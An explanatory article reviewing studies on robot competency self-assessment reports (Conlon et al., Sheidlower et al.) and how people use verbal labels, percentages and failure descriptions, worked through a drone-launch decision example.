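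Every participant did some tasks without a report. In the others, a sentence appeared above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants got an *informed* report, which the software derived from 100 simulated attempts. The rest got a *random* report, with a phrase picked by chance from five between "very bad" and "very good". Conlon and colleagues also gave some participants a robot that drove well and others one that chose its moves at random half the time.

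Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If *p* is the chance of success, letting the robot drive would leave them with an average of 5*p* points, while aborting would leave them with 2. Someone choosing only between these two options should therefore abort if the chance of success was below 40%, a much lower threshold than the 84% in the drone example. Steering by hand was often a good third option, since 20 moves used up only 2 points.

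Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), compared with 0.35 for the difference between good and bad drivers. But their test statistic was 19.8 over 904 tasks, which gives a V of √(19.8/904), or about 0.15, so the effect of the reports may be smaller than they state. Their test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

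Participants aborted more missions when they had a report, probably because it warned them that a task was difficult. Some of those missions would have failed, but others could have succeeded, so having fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean a better score. The drone's operator faces the same tradeoff, since a forecast that kept the drone on the ground every day would prevent all crashes but also stop it from doing any work.

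Informed reports didn't significantly increase trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability both rose slightly (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25). A good driver raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, so people's trust depended much more on how the robot drove than on what it reported.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports better performance, better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. The project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers as reports of the same 155-person study, so they count as one piece of evidence, and the weak results for trust apply to both.

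### When people follow bad reports

Conlon and colleagues also measured who did the driving:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves)/(all moves)

If the robot made 10 moves and the participant made 30, the result is −0.5. Participants did more of the driving after reports of "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after "good" or "very good" ones, which shows that they understood the phrases well enough to act on them. But they tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate.

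The random reports show that a report can influence people even when it contains no information. Participants had little chance to discover that these reports were uninformative, since they did only about four tasks with reports. Over months of flying, an operator might notice that flights rated "very good" failed as often as those rated "bad". Conlon and colleagues left random reports out of their test of mission outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether a random report led to more failures than no report.

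Nor do random reports represent the most likely kind of bad self-assessment. A random phrase is too pessimistic about as often as it is too optimistic, while learned world models tend to be consistently optimistic. The drone can illustrate the difference. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of calm days and 40% of windy ones, half of all days are windy, and the operator can't tell which kind of day it is without a report. These are the average results per day for an operator who launches whenever the report is encouraging:

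| Report | Average value per day |
|---|---|
| None (the operator always waits) | 2.0 |
| Always right about the kind of day | 4.75 |
| Random, encouraging half the time | −2.1 |
| Always encouraging | −6.25 |

With these numbers, following a report that is equally accurate on windy and calm days is better than always waiting only if the report is right more than 80% of the time. The required accuracy is high because launching loses 20 on average on a windy day but gains only 7.5 on a calm day. If the loss from a failure were smaller, a less accurate report would be worth following.

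Even the informed reports may have been too optimistic for some participants. As the paper describes it, the software simulated the robot's normal driving, even for people whose robot then made random moves half the time. If so, their forecasts were based on a robot that drove better than theirs. An operator could face the same problem if a drone had a damaged propeller but its forecast was based on an undamaged one.

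Participants still sometimes let the robot drive after a "bad" or "very bad" report. Conlon and colleagues suggest studying whether people are biased toward using automation even when it reports low confidence. Warnings may therefore be less effective than designers expect, and an encouraging report can still do harm.

A record of past results might help people judge how much to rely on a forecast. Rechkemmer and Yin showed people several indicators of a machine learning model's performance at once. People's willingness to follow the model's predictions generally depended more on its accuracy, whether they had been told it or had seen it themselves, than on its stated confidence. An operator who knows that the drone's forecasts have often been too high in wind may trust today's 90% less. But someone has to collect that record, and a good record from calm weather could make a forecast for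 windy weather look more reliable than it is.

### How people read a success rate

The two Colorado experiments used phrases. Sheidlower and colleagues studied numbers, as well as descriptions of how a robot might fail. Their online study asked people about 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door, that robot arms had attempted in published research. After excluding 11 of the 112 people they recruited, they had 101 participants. For each task, a participant saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four kinds of information:

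- the robot's estimate of its success rate on the task
- its description of the most likely failure
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of a real failure on a similar task

The participant rated the robot and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. Sheidlower and colleagues chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate. They presented measured results as the robot's own estimates, so the study tests how people use accurate self-assessments, which real robots often can't provide.

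Participants understood the rates more or less as experts intend them. The higher the rate, the more comfortable they were with the robot doing the task in their home, and the more they trusted it to work alone. The rate accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their answers about comfort and trust. Descriptions of possible failures, such as dropping something, made people feel better informed but not more comfortable.

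Feeling informed didn't make people good at predicting results. The estimated success rate was the only information that significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. The 61.9% figure probably understates people's ability, because nobody asked them for a yes-or-no prediction. Sheidlower and colleagues counted "agree" or "strongly agree" with a statement of confidence as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure.

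Another result suggests a risk of over-reliance. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. For the drone operator, launching at 76% is worth 7.6 − 9.6 = −2 on average, compared with 2 for waiting. Being confident in a robot isn't the same as deciding to use it, and a 76% success rate would be high enough if a failure lost only 10. But only five participants mentioned using a threshold, so operators may need help working out what rate is high enough.

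Most participants found each kind of information useful. The success rate on a similar task was useful to 84% of them, the estimated rate to 79%, real failures on similar tasks to 71% and the estimated failure to 63%. Participants preferred to rely on real data in 31 responses and on estimates in 30. Those who doubted the estimates wanted evidence that the robot had done something similar. Others preferred the estimate because it was about the task in question.

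Nineteen participants said that the value of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, which is hard to measure. Sheidlower and colleagues tried comparing written descriptions of the tasks by computer and asking language models, but they got more consistent results from three people who judged which tasks required the same skills. Those judgments suit kitchen chores better than flying, because a calm flight and a windy one require much the same skills but the drone's results were very different.

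When asked what else they would like to know, participants most often wanted more of the same kinds of information. Many also asked about the robot's strength, sensors and speed, the range of places where it had worked, and how serious a failure would be. In the smaller in-person study, where 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, one participant asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone.

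### What each form of report offers the drone's operator

None of these experiments compared phrases, percentages and other formats in a launch decision, but the deployment rule shows which formats contain enough information to make that decision. The table uses the earlier example of 25 invented flights in strong wind, with a standard of three targets. The failures in the last row are also invented but resemble the problems in the drone study.

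| Form | What the operator would read | Can the deployment rule use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | Fair confidence in visiting three or more targets | No, because it isn't a probability |
| Percentage | 56% chance of visiting three or more targets | Yes, for that standard |
| Distribution | None 4%, one 12%, two 28%, three 40%, four 16% | Yes, for any standard |
| Likely failures | Headwind drains the battery before the third target; drone drifts off its path and arrives late | Not alone, but it helps to estimate the loss |

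An operator who reads a competency rating of "fair" has to guess what probability it stands for, and the designer's idea of "fair" may be wrong for an operator with more to lose.

With a percentage, the operator doesn't have to guess. At 56%, launching is worth 5.6 − 17.6 = −12 on average, so the operator should wait. Sheidlower and colleagues note that people may interpret a probability differently depending on how it is presented, and their study gave each rate in two ways, such as "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". The drone could likewise report that it visited at least three targets on 14 of 25 simulated flights, or 56%, which would also show the operator how few flights there were.

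A distribution is more useful when partial success has value. Suppose the operator gains 3 points for each target visited and loses 4 points for every flight, whatever the outcome. The simulated flights visited 2.52 targets on average, so a launch is worth 2.52 × 3 − 4 = 3.56 points on average, more than the 2 points from waiting. The operator should now launch, even though the chance of visiting three targets is still only 56%. But the extra numbers take longer to read, and an operator in a hurry might look only at the most likely result, three targets.

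Descriptions of failures can also affect the decision by changing the operator's estimate of the loss. If the typical failure is a drone that lands safely after visiting two targets, the loss might be 5 instead of 40. The threshold then falls to 7/15, or about 47%, so a 56% chance of success is enough. If the typical failure is a crash near a road, the loss could be much more than 40. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both the common failures and the worst ones. That makes sense here, because a list of common failures could leave out a rare crash.

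A description can also help an operator find a better plan, such as one that leaves out a distant target the drone has trouble reaching. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot that might drop a vase. The owner could stand close enough to catch it.

For most launches, the best report is therefore probably the percentage chance of meeting the operator's own standard, with a short note on the likely and worst failures and the full distribution available on request. The software could also display the operator's threshold beside the forecast, as "56%, and you need 84%". It would be better for the operator to set that threshold before seeing the forecast, because someone who wants to fly could otherwise lower it by deciding that a failure wouldn't be so bad.

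### How far the evidence reaches

Only the delivery study asked people to approve or reject whole missions. Sheidlower and colleagues asked people how they felt about robots they would never own. In the crater study, everyone started the task and could take over from the robot at any time, so a report could help them even if they had been wrong to start. An operator may not be able to take over a drone that is out of radio range or too hard to fly by hand in strong wind.

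The participants were also mostly members of the public, working online for small payments. Lay participants are less of a problem here than in some research, since many operators aren't engineers. But even ten days of training gives an operator experience that these participants lacked, and they risked losing only a few bonus points, not causing a real crash. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) finds that expertise affects how well a robot performs after someone intervenes. Trained operators might use a forecast better because they know how wind affects a drone, or they might ignore a correct warning because they have flown in worse conditions.

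Research with physical robots has begun. Israelsen and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants could see the physical results of a robot's successes and failures, and they describe its findings as similar. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a ground robot that updated its forecasts as it explored. The study examined whether the forecasts helped people divide their attention between the robot and other work, a possible benefit that counting failures would not measure. In *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where Sawicki spent two weeks, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024).

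The delivery study and the crater study both compared competency reports with no report at all, so they show that some information about competency can be better than none. A real operator would probably have a wind limit on a card or a table of test results. A forecast that takes a minute to compute needs to improve on those, and neither study tested whether it does.

A better test would give trained drone operators a series of launch decisions in different winds. One group would have a wind meter and a fixed limit, and another would also have forecasts, some of them deliberately too optimistic. The researchers would set the gains and losses in advance and compare each decision with the best one under those terms. If the limit alone led to the right decision 70% of the time and forecasts raised that to 80%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 independent decisions in each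 group. The test would need more decisions if each operator made many, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.
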